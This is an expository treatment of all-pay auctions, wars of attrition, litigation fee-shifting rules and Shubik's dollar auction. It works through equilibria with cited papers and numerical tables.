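With equal values, the two rules collect the same amount on average, but total payments can reach many times the value of the prize only in the second-price auction. *Comparing Complete Information All-Pay Auctions* (Vartiainen, 2007) proved that the second-price auction collects more when values are unequal and costs are proportional to bids. The first-price rule leaves Ann a profit, while bidders who randomise in the second-price auction together pay, on average, the whole expected value of the prize.

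Vartiainen also allows the cost of a bid to rise more than proportionally. If both bidders have the same cost function c(x), the formulas become c(x)/v and 1 − exp(−c(x)/v), so both auctions still have equilibria, but the revenue comparison can change. For a prize of 1 and a cost equal to the square of the bid, the first-price auction collects about 1.33 and the second-price auction about 1.25. First-price bidders keep to bids with a low cost, whereas second-price bidders sometimes bid far more.

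The second-price formula also works only if total costs grow without limit. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and staying in gets cheaper over time, so that each player's total cost approaches 100 but never exceeds it. Under the formula, each player then has a 37% chance of never leaving. *Nonlinear War of Attrition with Complete Information*, a set of lecture notes, includes a condition that rules this out.

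### Which second-price equilibrium?

Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson (1988), in *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information*, showed that the pure equilibria and the symmetric one are the ends of a continuum. One player, say Beth, leaves at the start with probability q, and if she stays, both behave as in the symmetric equilibrium. For a prize of 100 and q = 50%, on average Ann earns 50, Beth earns zero, and they spend 50 in total. Only one player can have a positive chance of leaving at the start, because if both did, each would gain by waiting an instant to see whether the other left.

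Average total spending can therefore be anything from zero to v, depending on what the players do at the opening moment. In the first-price auction with two bidders, it depends only on the bidders' values.

The symmetric equilibrium is a natural prediction for contestants who cannot tell themselves apart. When their values differ, it gives a result that Levin calls strange, with Beth winning 62.5% of the time even though she values the prize less than Ann does. Beth's rate of leaving must keep Ann indifferent, so it depends on Ann's value. Because that value is higher, Beth must leave more slowly than Ann. Levin suggests that it may be more realistic for Beth to leave at once.

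The model moves in that direction if each player has a small chance, say 1%, of being someone who never gives up. Levin shows that the equilibrium is then unique, and that the probability of being ordinary must reach zero at the same moment for both players, because an ordinary player has no reason to fight someone who will never leave. With values of 100 and 60, his formula gives Beth about an 84% chance of leaving immediately. If she stays, every ordinary player has left by the time each has spent about 276, so ordinary players' spending has a ceiling even though the rules do not set one.

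Georgiadis, Kim and Kwon (2019), in *The Absence of Attrition in the War of Attrition under Complete Information*, found another reason to doubt the randomised equilibria. If payoffs fluctuate randomly during the contest and the players get different amounts for leaving, every equilibrium in which players respond to current conditions is pure.

Vartiainen, by contrast, sets the pure equilibria aside, reading Hendricks and colleagues as having shown that they are never subgame perfect when players can see whether the rival is still in. Whether they are subgame perfect depends on what Ann plans to do if Beth unexpectedly stays. If Ann plans to leave at 150, the equilibrium is not subgame perfect, because Beth would hold on once the contest reached 149. It is subgame perfect if Ann plans never to leave, because Ann is right to stay as long as she expects Beth to leave at any moment, and Beth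 is right to leave as long as she expects Ann to stay for ever. The theorem by Hendricks and colleagues allows for this, so open play does not rule out an immediate surrender.

More contestants can make the randomised equilibrium harder to sustain. Wang (2025), in *Memoryless-Strategy Equilibria of a N-Player War of Attrition Game with Complete Information*, studies equilibria in which players leave at constant rates. When there is one fewer prize than players, such an equilibrium always exists for two players. For three or more, Wang guarantees one only if the weakest player is not too weak compared with the average.

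Private information changes where the randomness comes from. If each bidder knows only her own value, she can choose a definite bid, and her rival faces a random one because the values vary. Krishna and Morgan derived the symmetric equilibria for this case, on the condition that the bidders' information is not too closely related. If values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 100, their formulas give these bids:

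| Value to the bidder | First-price bid | Second-price bid |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12.5 | 19 |
| 90 | 40.5 | 140 |
| 99 | 49 | 362 |

The first-price bid never exceeds 50, while the second-price bid grows without limit as the value approaches 100. A bidder with a value of 99 knows that almost nobody has more reason to stay than she does, so a rival who is still in at a high level is likely to leave soon. The two auctions also still differ in their number of equilibria. Amann and Leininger (1996) proved that, in their model with private information, the first-price auction has one equilibrium and the second-price auction has infinitely many. Nalebuff and Riley found that even a visible difference with no effect on payoffs can support very unequal behaviour in the second-price auction.

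### Siegel's general result

The first-price results extend well beyond bids of money. Siegel (2009), in *All-Pay Contests*, studied contests in which each player chooses a score, such as an amount of influence or the quality of a design. Scores have no upper limit, players may have different costs and head starts, and the highest scorers each win one of k identical prizes. There are more players than prizes. Siegel makes three assumptions:

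- A player's payoff from winning, and the payoff from losing, change continuously with the player's own score and never rise with it.
- Winning with the starting score is worth something and losing with it costs nothing, but winning with a high enough score is worse than losing with the starting score.
- At a score where winning is worth exactly zero, losing costs something.

A player's reach is the highest score at which the payoff from winning is zero. Siegel ranks the players from highest reach to lowest and, in a contest with k prizes, calls the reach of player k + 1 the threshold. With one prize, the threshold is the second-highest reach. A player's power is their payoff from winning with a score equal to the threshold. Under two conditions discussed below, each player's expected payoff in every equilibrium equals their power, or zero if their power is negative.

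For example, three firms might lobby for a monopoly worth 100. Reaching a certain level of influence costs the first firm 70, the second 100 and the third more than 100. If that level is the second-highest reach, the first firm's power is 100 − 70 = 30, so on average it earns 30 and the other two earn zero. Total spending averages 70. These averages can be calculated without working out the firms' strategies, which can be complicated. If the third firm can acquire a little influence very cheaply, it must sometimes compete in equilibrium, even though it earns zero on average.

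The first firm earns at least 30 because it can choose a score just above the threshold, where neither rival will follow. It also cannot earn more. If it always stayed well below the threshold, the second firm could win for certain with a score below the threshold and make a profit, but Siegel shows that the second firm must earn zero. The first firm must therefore sometimes choose scores close to the threshold or above it, where even a certain win is worth no more than about 30. Every score it uses must earn the same, so its overall payoff has the same limit.

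The conditions are that only player k + 1 has a power of exactly zero, and that this player would profit from winning with certainty at any score below the threshold. A two-player contest for a prize of 100 shows what can happen when the second condition fails. Beth's cost climbs to 100 at a score of 0.5, stays there up to a score of 1, and then rises again. Ann's cost is 90 times her score. The threshold is 1 and Ann's power is 10. She earns 10 in one equilibrium, but 55 in another where competition stops at a score of 0.5. Identical players break the first condition because they all have a power of zero, but Siegel proves separately that they always earn zero.

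These conditions matter for predicting payoffs but are not needed for an equilibrium to exist. Siegel proves that every contest satisfying the three basic assumptions has an equilibrium, however the rules break ties. This holds even when the rules set no maximum score, because under the second assumption even a certain win is worse than staying out once the score is high enough.

The second-price auction falls outside Siegel's framework because the winner's payment depends on the rival's bid, and bidding higher never increases what the winner pays against a low-bidding rival. It nevertheless has equilibria. A very high bid still exposes the bidder to a large loss if the rival also bids high.

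## When the stakes grow with the spending

In the auctions above, the prize was worth the same however much the players spent. In many contests, spending changes what the players stand to gain or lose. The loser of a lawsuit may have to pay the winner's lawyers as well as her own, soldiers damage the territory they are fighting over, and a firm that wins a research race may profit from what its rival discovered. Such effects can push bids to many times the value of the original prize. An equilibrium usually still exists, but not when extra spending costs the eventual winner too little.

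### A contest with spillovers

A spillover is an effect of one player's spending on the other's payoff, beyond deciding who wins. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (2012), in *Contests with Rank-Order Spillovers*, studied two-player contests in which the size of the spillover depends on who is ahead. Each player may spend any amount from zero up. If a player spends x and her rival spends y, her payoff is

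- v − βx − δy if she is ahead
- −γ − αx − θy if she is behind

and a coin toss settles ties. Here v is the prize and γ is a fixed penalty for losing. Their sum, V = v + γ, is positive. The winner bears a share β of her own spending and the loser a share α of hers. The other two numbers measure the harm from the rival's spending, δ for the winner and θ for the loser, and a negative number means a benefit. In the first-price all-pay auction, α and β are 1 and the rest are zero. In the second-price all-pay auction, α and δ are 1 and the rest are zero.

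Suppose both women have spent x and Ann is just behind. By edging ahead she exchanges −γ − αx − θx for v − βx − δx, a gain of

V + ηx, where η = α + θ − β − δ.

These are the stakes at x. In both fixed-prize auctions, η is zero, so the stakes stay at V. If η is positive, the stakes grow with the spending.

For a symmetric equilibrium, let F(x) be the chance that Beth spends x or less, and f(x) its density, the rate at which F rises. If Ann raises her spending from x by a small amount dx, she overtakes Beth with probability f(x)dx and gains the stakes. The extra amount costs her β per unit if she was already ahead, which has probability F(x), and α per unit if she is still behind. She is indifferent when

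f(x)(V + ηx) = βF(x) + α(1 − F(x)) = α + (β − α)F(x).

Baye and colleagues derive the same equation and then work out when its solution is an equilibrium. If α and β are both positive, there is exactly one symmetric equilibrium, in which the players randomise. This holds whatever δ and θ are, so the equilibrium exists however much the players harm each other, as long as each pays something for her own spending whether she wins or loses.

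This follows from the equation, whose right-hand side never falls below the smaller of α and β, so f(x) is at least that number divided by V + ηx. Even if the stakes grow, the density shrinks no faster than 1/x. A density shrinking at that rate adds about the same probability each time x doubles, so the total must reach 1 at some finite bid. Anyone who bids more than that pays β for each extra unit and wins no more often.

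Stakes can also shrink as bids rise. Suppose Ann and Beth each value their joint business at 100, and the higher bidder buys the other out at her own bid. The loser pays nothing and receives the winner's bid, so α = 0, β = 1, θ = −1 and η = −2. At a bid of x, the stakes are 100 − 2x. They reach zero at a bid of 50, where buying and selling are equally good, so both bid 50 and neither needs to randomise.

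### When the winner's spending hurts the loser

Suppose both players pay their own costs in full, and each unit the winner spends also costs the loser θ, as when two animals injure each other in a fight over territory. Then α = β = 1, δ = 0 and η = θ. The condition becomes f(x) = 1/(V + θx), which gives

F(x) = ln(1 + θx/V)/θ.

This reaches 1 at x = V(exp(θ) − 1)/θ, the highest bid anyone makes. For a prize of 100 and no fixed penalty for losing:

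| Harm per unit, θ | Highest bid | Average bid | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 130 | 59 | −30 |
| 1 | 172 | 72 | −72 |
| 2 | 319 | 110 | −219 |
| 5 | 2,948 | 570 | −2,848 |

The highest bid grows exponentially with θ but is always finite. Both players expect to lose money because even a player who spends nothing loses θ times her rival's average spending. Every other bid she might make in equilibrium gives her the same expected loss.

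When θ is 1 or more, the simple truncation argument fails at its first step. If Beth spends 1,000 and θ is 2, Ann loses 2,000 by staying out but only about 900 by spending slightly more than Beth. Whatever fixed amount Beth spends, Ann does better by spending slightly more. The equilibrium exists because Beth's spending is random and never exceeds 319, so Ann is certain to win if she spends 319 and gains nothing by spending more.

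If the loser's spending also hurts the winner, only the difference θ − δ affects the bids. When δ and θ are both 2, the players bid as they would in the first-price all-pay auction, choosing every amount from 0 to 100 with equal likelihood, but each expects to lose 100.

The same formula covers helpful spillovers, which Baye and colleagues use to model research races in which firms learn from each other. If the winner gains 1 for each unit the loser spent, and the loser gains nothing from the winner's spending, then δ = −1, θ = 0 and η = 1. The bids are the same as in the table for θ = 1, up to 172, but the firms' expected payoff is zero instead of −72, so an observer could not tell from the spending alone whether the contest was harmful.

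Rivalry for its own sake also raises the stakes. Suppose each player cares only about the difference between her payoff and her rival's. Winning a prize of 100 then also means denying it to the rival, so V is 200, and bids spread evenly between 0 and 200. On average, the two together spend 200 on a prize worth 100, and each loses 50 in money. Either could avoid the loss by staying out, but that would let her rival get ahead.

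### Lawsuits in which the loser pays

Under the American rule, each side in a lawsuit pays its own lawyers whatever the verdict. Under the British rule, the loser pays for both sides. Under Continental rules, the loser pays her own costs and part of the winner's. *Comparative Analysis of Litigation Systems* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 2000) models a trial as an all-pay auction in which the two sides start with equally good cases and the one that spends more on lawyers wins.

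Let β be the share of her own costs that the winner bears, while the loser reimburses the remaining 1 − β. With β = 0.5, if Ann spends 80 and beats Beth, who spends 60, Ann pays 40 in total and Beth pays 100. Under the British rule, Ann would pay nothing and Beth would pay 140.

In terms of the general model, α = 1, δ = 0 and θ = 1 − β, so η = 2(1 − β). More spending raises the stakes twice over, because it increases both the bill that a winner can pass on and the one that a loser has to take over. If both litigants know that the disputed asset is worth V to each of them, the highest bid is V(1 + β)/(2β²) and the average bid is V/(2β). For V = 100:

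| Winner's share of her own costs, β | Highest bid | Average bid | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (American rule) | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 300 | 100 | −50 |
| 0.1 | 5,500 | 500 | −450 |
| 0.01 | 505,000 | 5,000 | −4,950 |

Two litigants who foresaw such losses would have good reason to settle, but the model starts once they are in court. There, a litigant who spends nothing loses the case and owes part of her opponent's costs.

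The effect of a cost-shifting rule depends on how it shifts costs as well as how much it shifts. In 1991, a council chaired by US Vice President Dan Quayle proposed that the loser reimburse the winner, but only up to the amount the loser had spent. In this model, the proposal raises the highest bid from 100 to 150 and leaves the average at 50. Under the Quayle rule, a litigant controls the size of her own penalty, which under a Continental rule depends on what her opponent spends.

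### The British rule

At β = 0, the equation for a symmetric equilibrium still has a solution:

F(x) = 1 − √(V/(V + 2x)).

The distribution is a proper probability distribution, but the probability of a large bid falls very slowly as the bid grows. With V = 100, a litigant has a 22% chance of spending more than 1,000 and a 7% chance of spending more than 10,000. Her average spending is infinite. Because the loser pays the winner's bill, an opponent facing this distribution has an expected payoff of minus infinity, whatever the opponent bids. Baye and colleagues require finite expected payoffs in equilibrium, so they conclude that the contest has no symmetric equilibrium.

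There is no equilibrium with finite payoffs, even if Ann and Beth use different strategies. If Beth's average spending is finite, Ann can spend enough to make both her chance of losing and her expected bill from losing as small as she likes. Winning is free, so she can bring her payoff as close to 100 as she wants. In an equilibrium she would therefore have to earn at least 100, and so would Beth, but there is only one prize of 100. If Beth's average spending is infinite, Ann's expected payoff is minus infinity.

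This result depends on requiring payoffs to be finite. If Ann compares two bids by averaging the difference between their payoffs, the average is zero when Beth follows the formula, so Ann has no reason to prefer either bid. But simply allowing payoffs of minus infinity would make the concept of equilibrium useless, because every bid would be equally bad and therefore a best reply.

The litigation paper deals with a different case, in which each side knows only what the asset is worth to itself. There a litigant chooses a definite amount that depends on her value. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 100, the formulas of Baye and colleagues give these amounts:

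| Value to the litigant | American rule | Half of winner's costs reimbursed | British rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12.5 | 18.5 | 33 |
| 90 | 40.5 | 94 | 1,620 |
| 99 | 49 | 129 | about 167,000 |

They prove that average spending is proportional to 1/β and doesn't depend on α. The American and Quayle rules therefore lead to the same average spending, while reimbursing half of the winner's costs doubles it. As β approaches zero, average spending grows without limit. At β = 0, the formula still gives a finite amount for every value below 100, but the average over all values is infinite, so any litigant who might lose expects an infinite loss.

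The working paper nevertheless includes the British rule and ranks it as the most expensive. The published *Comparative Analysis of Litigation Systems* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 2005) assumes that α and β are both positive, so it treats the British rule as a limiting case of the Continental one. Its result applies as the winner's share of her costs shrinks towards zero, but does not establish an equilibrium with finite payoffs at zero.

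Osório and Luppi (2019) explain in *Argumentation Quantity and Quality* that the same problem arises in a lottery contest, where the higher spender can lose because a litigant's chance of winning is her share of total spending. If Ann spends x and Beth spends y, Ann loses with probability y/(x + y), in which case she pays x + y. Her expected bill is therefore y, however much she spends. Since spending more improves her chances without raising her expected bill, she always wants to spend more.

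Diminishing returns can stop the escalation. Osório and Luppi cite a 1999 result by Farmer and Pecorino for contests in which a litigant's weight in the lottery is her spending raised to some power. Litigants go to trial under the British rule only if that power is below one half. For powers between one half and 1, the equations still have a finite solution, but both sides expect to lose money and would avoid court if they could.

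Real disputes do reach trial under the British rule, which Osório and Luppi describe as the most common way of shifting legal fees. They explain this by arguing that each litigant can use part of her opponent's argument. In their example, a third of each argument helps the other side. More spending then no longer pays for itself, and each litigant spends a quarter of the disputed sum. Other researchers they cite assume that courts reimburse only part of the winner's costs, which keeps β above zero. Giving both litigants the same spending limit would also restore an equilibrium in the auction version.

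### Prizes that grow with the winner's spending

Sometimes the winner's spending increases the prize, as when a company's investment makes the market it captures more profitable. Suppose the winner receives 100 plus k for each unit she spent. She effectively pays only a fraction β = 1 − k of her spending, while a loser pays all of hers. Spending can then reach 100/(1 − k), which is 200 for k = 0.5, 1,000 for k = 0.9 and 10,000 for k = 0.99.

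At k = 1, the winner recovers everything she spent and gains 100, so only the loser ends up paying. This contest is known as the sad loser auction, which Baye and colleagues trace to Riley and Samuelson. Bids no longer have an upper limit and average spending is infinite, but the contest has an equilibrium, with F(x) = x/(100 + x). A bid of x gains 100 with probability x/(100 + x) and loses x with probability 100/(100 + x), so it breaks even on average. Infinite average spending is less of a problem here than under the British rule because a loser doesn't pay her rival's bill.

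Once k exceeds 1, there is no equilibrium of any kind. Whatever distribution Beth uses, Ann can spend so much that she almost certainly wins, and beyond that point her expected payoff rises without limit as she spends more. Even a player with no rival would have no best choice, because each extra unit spent would return more than it cost.

Returns on spending often diminish, so consider a prize worth A times x to the power p, where x is what the winner spent. A symmetric equilibrium again has an expected payoff of zero for every bid, which means F(x)Ax^p − x = 0, or

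F(x) = x^(1 − p)/A.

The highest bid is A to the power 1/(1 − p). For A = 2:

| Power, p | Highest bid | Average bid |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 1,024 | 93 |
| 0.99 | about 10³⁰ | about 10²⁸ |

In each of these equilibria, half of all bids are below 1, so the high averages come from rare, very large bids. The figures are also very sensitive to A when p is close to 1. At p = 0.9, raising A from 2 to 2.2 increases the highest bid from 1,024 to about 2,656. Someone who estimated A and p from past contests could establish that an equilibrium existed and still have little idea how high the bids could be.

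With A = 2 and p = 0.9, an extra unit of spending adds more than one unit to the prize until spending reaches about 357. After that it adds less, and at 1,024 the winner has spent as much as the prize is worth. If p = 1 and A is still 2, the prize is always worth twice what the winner spent, and no equilibrium exists. This result depends on A. If A were less than 1, even a certain winner would lose money on every unit, so both players would spend nothing.

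### Infinite prizes

A prize of infinite value causes a different problem. Any bid with some chance of winning has an infinite expected payoff, even after subtracting its cost, so a one-in-a-million chance of winning is as good as certainty. In a first-price all-pay auction, it is an equilibrium for both players to bid 5 or for both to bid 5 million, because neither can improve on an even chance of an infinite prize. Almost any level of spending is possible, so the theory can't predict how much the players will spend.

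There is no longer an equilibrium if the players compare their chances of winning first and consider cost only when the chances are equal. Each then wants to outbid the other at any price, as in the larger-number game.

Another approach is to start with a finite prize and let its value grow. Every finite prize gives an equilibrium, but as the prize grows, the probability shifts to higher and higher bids without limit, as it does when the cap rises in the larger-number game. These equilibria therefore do not approach any distribution of bids. To predict how people will compete for a "priceless" prize, we also need to specify how they trade a better chance of winning against its cost. A fixed prize of a trillion dollars still has the usual equilibrium, with larger numbers.

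### What the winner's last unit must cost

In an all-pay contest, the safe condition is that beyond some level of spending, each extra unit costs the winner more than she gains from it, by at least some fixed positive amount. Her gain includes any growth in the prize and any costs she can pass on to the loser. In the linear model, this means that β is positive.

At β = 0, an extra unit costs the winner nothing, and existence depends on the other spillovers. The conditions in Baye and colleagues then reduce to a simple test for contests in which the loser pays something for her own spending. A symmetric equilibrium exists if the winner's spending does not affect the loser, or if θ is less than δ. These are the results for several contests with V = 100:

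| Contest | β | δ | α | θ | Symmetric equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price all-pay auction | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Bids up to 100 |
| Loser reimburses half the winner's costs | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | Bids up to 300 |
| Second-price all-pay auction | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | No highest bid, average 100 |
| Sad loser auction | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No highest bid, infinite average |
| British litigation rule | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | None |
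| Larger-number game | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |

If β is negative, so that extra spending earns the winner a net profit, no symmetric equilibrium exists.

Whether an equilibrium exists also depends on whether losers pay their own bids. Suppose only the winner pays her bid, as in an ordinary auction, but the loser suffers harm equal to the winner's payment. The winner bears the full cost of her last unit, so β = 1. Yet the stakes stay at 100 however high the bidding goes, and a high losing bid costs the bidder no more than a low one. This game has no symmetric equilibrium. In an all-pay contest, the risk of bidding high, losing and still having to pay gives players a reason to bid low some of the time.

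### Players with different costs

Betto and Thomas impose a similar condition on contests between unequal players. They rule out very high bids and also require that each extra unit of spending cost a player more than it adds to the prize she would win. The prize of Ax^p fails this second requirement at low levels of spending, so their theorem does not cover it even when an equilibrium exists.

The paper shows that, in the contests it does cover, the player with higher costs can come out ahead, even if both players value the prize in the same way. Suppose the prize is worth 100 minus what the loser spent, as in a fight that damages the territory. Beth pays 1 per unit of effort. Ann pays 2 per unit for the first 20 units, 0.6 per unit for the next 45, and 1 per unit after that. Ann's total cost is higher than Beth's at every level of effort.

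If the prize were fixed at 100, Beth's advantage would earn her 2 on average, and Ann would earn nothing. When bids damage the prize, Ann earns about 8.8 and Beth earns nothing. Ann will make low bids, where her costs rise fastest, only if a slightly higher bid would often take her past Beth. In equilibrium, Beth must therefore bid low more often. Her low bids do little damage, so the prize tends to be worth more when Ann wins. To keep Ann indifferent at higher bids too, Beth must also stay out about 9% of the time, which gives Ann her profit.

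In contests like this, a player may gain by committing to a less efficient way of competing. Betto and Thomas also warn that cutting the weaker player's costs to help her may leave her worse off.

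## The open ascending dollar auction, with and without budgets

Unlike bidders in a sealed-bid contest, bidders in Shubik's dollar auction see every bid and can respond to it. If nothing limits the bidding, the auction has infinitely many subgame perfect equilibria. It has only one if bids rise in fixed steps and at least one of two bidders has a finite budget, however large.

### Bidding without a last move

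The usual way to solve a game in which players take turns is backward induction, which finds the best choice at the last move, then at the move before it, and so on back to the start. The dollar auction has no last move, because a bidder who is behind can always raise again. The alternative is to propose a pair of strategies and check that neither bidder could gain by deviating from hers at any point.

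Suppose Beth plans to raise at every turn and Ann plans to quit at every turn. As in the second-price auction, these plans form a subgame perfect equilibrium. Even if the bidding had reached $50.10 for Ann and $50.05 for Beth, Beth could pay another 10 cents and expect to win the dollar, because Ann plans to quit. Reversing the roles gives a second equilibrium.

In Dekel and colleagues' model, both bidders get a payoff of minus infinity if the auction never ends. So if both planned to keep raising forever, either could do better by quitting.

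In their simplest model, Ann and Beth take turns and Ann moves first. Ann must exceed Beth's bid to stay in, while Beth only has to match Ann's. Each can add at most one step, δ, at a time, and a bidder who doesn't raise is out. If the prize is worth v₁ to Ann and v₂ to Beth, and neither has a budget, these are all the ways in which equilibrium play can go:

- Ann leaves at her first turn.
- Ann leaves at her first turn with some probability between 0 and 1. If she stays, Beth leaves with probability δ/v₁ at each of her turns, and Ann leaves with probability δ/v₂ at each of her later turns.
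- Ann bids for certain at her first turn. Beth then leaves with some probability of at least δ/v₁, which may be 1. If she stays, both leave at the same rates as above from then on.

The opening moves can vary between equilibria, but the rates at which bidders leave later are fixed. As in the second-price auction, each bidder must leave at a rate that keeps her rival indifferent, which favours the bidder who values the prize less. If the prize is worth 102 cents to Ann and 62 cents to Beth, and bids rise in steps of 5 cents, Ann leaves at about 8% of her turns and Beth at about 5% of hers. If they use these rates from the first move, Beth wins 64% of the time.

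### A dollar in five-cent steps

Shubik's rules make each raise more expensive, because a bidder must top the standing bid. If Ann has bid 5 cents and Beth 10, Ann must raise her bid by two five-cent steps, to 15. Ødegaard and Zheng found an equilibrium in which the bidder who is behind raises with probability 1 − 2δ/v, where δ is the bid step and v is the value of the prize. For a one-dollar prize and five-cent steps, this probability is 1 − 10/100 = 90%.

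To check it, suppose Ann is behind. Raising costs her 10 cents. Beth then quits with probability 10%, which is worth 10 cents to Ann on average. Otherwise Beth raises and Ann is behind again, with an expected further gain of zero. Raising and quitting are therefore equally good for Ann, so she is willing to raise 90% of the time. The bidder in front has an expected further gain of 10 cents, equal to what she just paid to take the lead.

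Long bidding wars are possible in this equilibrium, but they become steadily less likely. Once the bids stand at 5 and 10 cents, the probabilities are:

| Outcome | Further raises needed | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The two bids together exceed a dollar | 9 | 39% |
| The higher bid exceeds a dollar | 19 | 13.5% |
| The two bids together exceed three dollars | 29 | 4.7% |
| The higher bid exceeds five dollars | 99 | 0.003% |

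The 13.5% figure is 0.9 to the 19th power. In the symmetric equilibrium of the second-price auction, the chance that both bidders are willing to spend more than v is almost the same.

What happens before the bids reach 5 and 10 depends on which equilibrium the bidders are playing. In Ødegaard and Zheng's version, both bid at the start and chance decides whose bid of 5 cents counts. The other bidder then tops it with some probability x, which can be anything from 0 to 95%:

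| Probability of topping the first bid, x | Opener's expected profit | Average total payments | Chance that a bid passes a dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95 cents | 5 cents | 0% |
| 50% | 45 cents | 55 cents | 7% |
| 95% | 0 cents | 100 cents | 13% |

If x were above 95%, nobody would want to open, so average payments never exceed a dollar. Shubik had conjectured that equilibrium play would bring the auctioneer more than that. He often saw totals of three to five dollars at parties, but in equilibrium, even with x at 95%, the total passes three dollars in fewer than one auction in twenty.

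### A third bidder

With three bidders, Shubik's rules allow someone to sit out a few rounds and return by topping the highest bid. Dekel and colleagues expected additional bidders to make no difference, because only the two strongest would matter. That would be reasonable if a bidder who skipped a turn could not return.

The two-rival equilibrium still exists when there are three bidders, with the third staying out. Ødegaard and Zheng (2022), in *Trilateral escalation in the dollar auction*, also found equilibria in which all three remain active. They again use the version in which every bidder pays, and assume that strategies depend only on the gaps between bids.

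Suppose the prize is a dollar, the step is 5 cents, and the bids stand at 30 for Ann, 25 for Beth and 20 for Carol. Beth and Carol both try to bid, and chance decides which of them succeeds:

- If Carol does, she pays another 15 cents to reach 35. The bids are again 5 cents apart, so the process starts over.
- If Beth does, she pays another 10 cents to reach 35, and Carol is now 15 cents behind her. Ann, in second place, pauses. Carol bids 40 with probability 22.5%, and the process starts over. Otherwise, the auction ends and Beth wins.

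Carol is willing to randomise because taking the lead would cost her 20 cents and be worth 20 cents. Ann's pause is more surprising. If Ann topped Beth, Carol would be 20 cents behind and would give up for good, leaving Ann in a two-way fight where the lead is worth only the 10 cents she had just paid for it. If Ann pauses and Carol bids, Ann drops to third place, 10 cents behind, but that position is worth 2.5 cents to her.

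When the bids are 30, 25 and 20 cents, Ann expects to gain a further 20 cents, Beth about 39 and Carol 2.5. In the two-rival equilibrium, Ann would expect 10 cents and the others nothing. Beth expects more than Ann, who is in the lead, because the auction can end in Beth's favour after one more raise. The bidding also tends to stop much sooner than in the two-rival equilibrium. From the start of the auction, the three together pay about 53 cents on average, and the chance that any bid passes a dollar is less than one in a thousand.

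With smaller steps, the third bidder can fall further behind before giving up for good. If the prize is worth more than about 57 steps, there is also an equilibrium in which she gives up only when she is six steps behind, instead of four. This distance is always an even number of steps. As the third bidder falls back, the other two take turns in the lead, so each can work out who will be leading when the auction may end. If the distance were odd, the bidder in second place would wait, because she would see that raising now would leave her behind at that point. The third bidder would then take the lead every time, and the bidding would never stop.

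Ødegaard and Zheng argue that the two-rival equilibrium is fragile when a third person can join in. If Carol unexpectedly pays 15 cents to take the lead, and Ann and Beth respond by switching to the three-way equilibrium, her position is worth 20 cents and everyone is better off. But Ann and Beth must understand her bid as an invitation to switch. If the two-rival fight continues instead, with Carol as one of the rivals, her lead is worth only 10 cents, so she loses 5 cents.

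### Why "nobody ever bids" is not an equilibrium

It isn't a Nash equilibrium for both players to always give up, although people often conclude that rational players would refuse to bid at all. If Beth plans never to bid, Ann can open with 5 cents and gain 95 cents.

Lescanne (2011), in *Rationality and Escalation in Infinite Extensive Games*, attributes the mistake to authors who cut the auction off at some limit, solve the shortened game by backward induction and apply the result to the unlimited one. *Bubbles are rational* (2013) makes the same criticism of Shubik and those who adopted his reasoning.

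Lescanne instead uses coinduction, a method that logicians developed for infinite objects. Lescanne takes the plans in which Ann always quits and Beth always raises, assumes that they are right from the next round onwards, and shows that they are then right in the current round too. Because rounds differ only in the money already spent, this proves the result for the whole game without a last round to start from. Lescanne checked the argument with Coq, a program that verifies each step of a proof. In *On the Rationality of Escalation*, Lescanne and Perrinel (2018) admit that they first believed giving up at every turn was an equilibrium, and changed their minds only when they could not get Coq to accept a proof.

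The warning about shortened games is sound, but Lescanne misdescribes their predicted outcome. Suppose Ann and Beth take turns, each raise tops the rival's bid by exactly 5 cents, and no bid may exceed $2.00. Ann can bid 5 cents, Beth 10, Ann 15 and so on, so Beth would make the $2.00 bid. If the bidding got that far, she would pay 10 cents more to win a dollar. Ann would therefore quit the turn before, which makes it worthwhile for Beth to raise the turn before that. Working back to the start, Beth always raises and Ann always quits. If the limit is $2.05, Ann has the last bid, so she always raises and Beth always quits.

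In the shortened game, one bidder therefore always raises and the other always quits, and each 5-cent increase in the limit swaps their roles. Both outcomes are equilibria of the unlimited auction, but the shortened games don't converge to either as the limit grows. In O'Neill's solution, the first bidder opens and wins. Lescanne incorrectly reports that O'Neill concluded nobody would bid.

Lescanne also claims that escalation is rational. At any turn, Ann can quit because she believes Beth will always raise, or raise because she believes Beth will always quit. Each choice is part of some equilibrium. If both always raise, the bidding goes on forever.

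This account describes how two sensible people might end up in a long bidding war, but their behaviour is not an equilibrium, because each must keep expecting the other to quit at the next turn despite having been wrong every time before. In the randomised equilibria, a bidder who raises knows that her rival will probably raise too, so long bidding wars can happen without mistaken beliefs, although they end with probability 1.

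Lescanne and Perrinel assign no payoff to endless bidding, arguing that no player could compute it. They require equilibrium plans to end the auction from every point it could reach. This rules out an equilibrium in which both players plan to keep raising forever, as does the payoff of minus infinity in Dekel and colleagues' model.

### O'Neill's sixty-cent opening

O'Neill assumed that both bidders have the same known budget and can raise by any number of nickels. He calculated that if each has $2.50, the first bidder should open with 60 cents and the other should stay silent.

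The derivation is easiest in nickels, which make the prize worth 20 and each budget 50. Nobody will add more than 19 at once. Adding 20 would at best break even, and O'Neill assumes that a player who would do equally well by bidding or not bidding does not bid. From there one can work backwards:

1. A bid of 50 wins, because the rival cannot afford to top it.
2. A bid of 31 wins if the rival has bid 30 or less. The rival would have to add at least 20 to reach 50, which she won't do. If she bids anything lower, the bidder at 31 can add 19 and reach 50.
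3. An opening bid of 12 wins. The rival starts from nothing and will go no higher than 19. The opener can then add 19 to reach 31, which wins by step 2.
4. An opening bid of 11 loses. The rival bids 12, the opener can then go no higher than 30, and the rival answers with 31.

Ann therefore opens with 12 nickels, or 60 cents, and earns 40 cents. O'Neill concluded that the auction is not a trap in itself.

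The winning levels lie 19 nickels apart, counting down from the budget, so the opening bid depends on what remains after subtracting 95 cents as often as possible while leaving something to bid:

| Budget of each bidder | Opening bid |
|---|---|
| $2.45 | 55 cents |
| $2.50 | 60 cents |
| $2.85 | 95 cents |
| $2.90 | 5 cents |
| $10 | 50 cents |
| $1 million | 55 cents |

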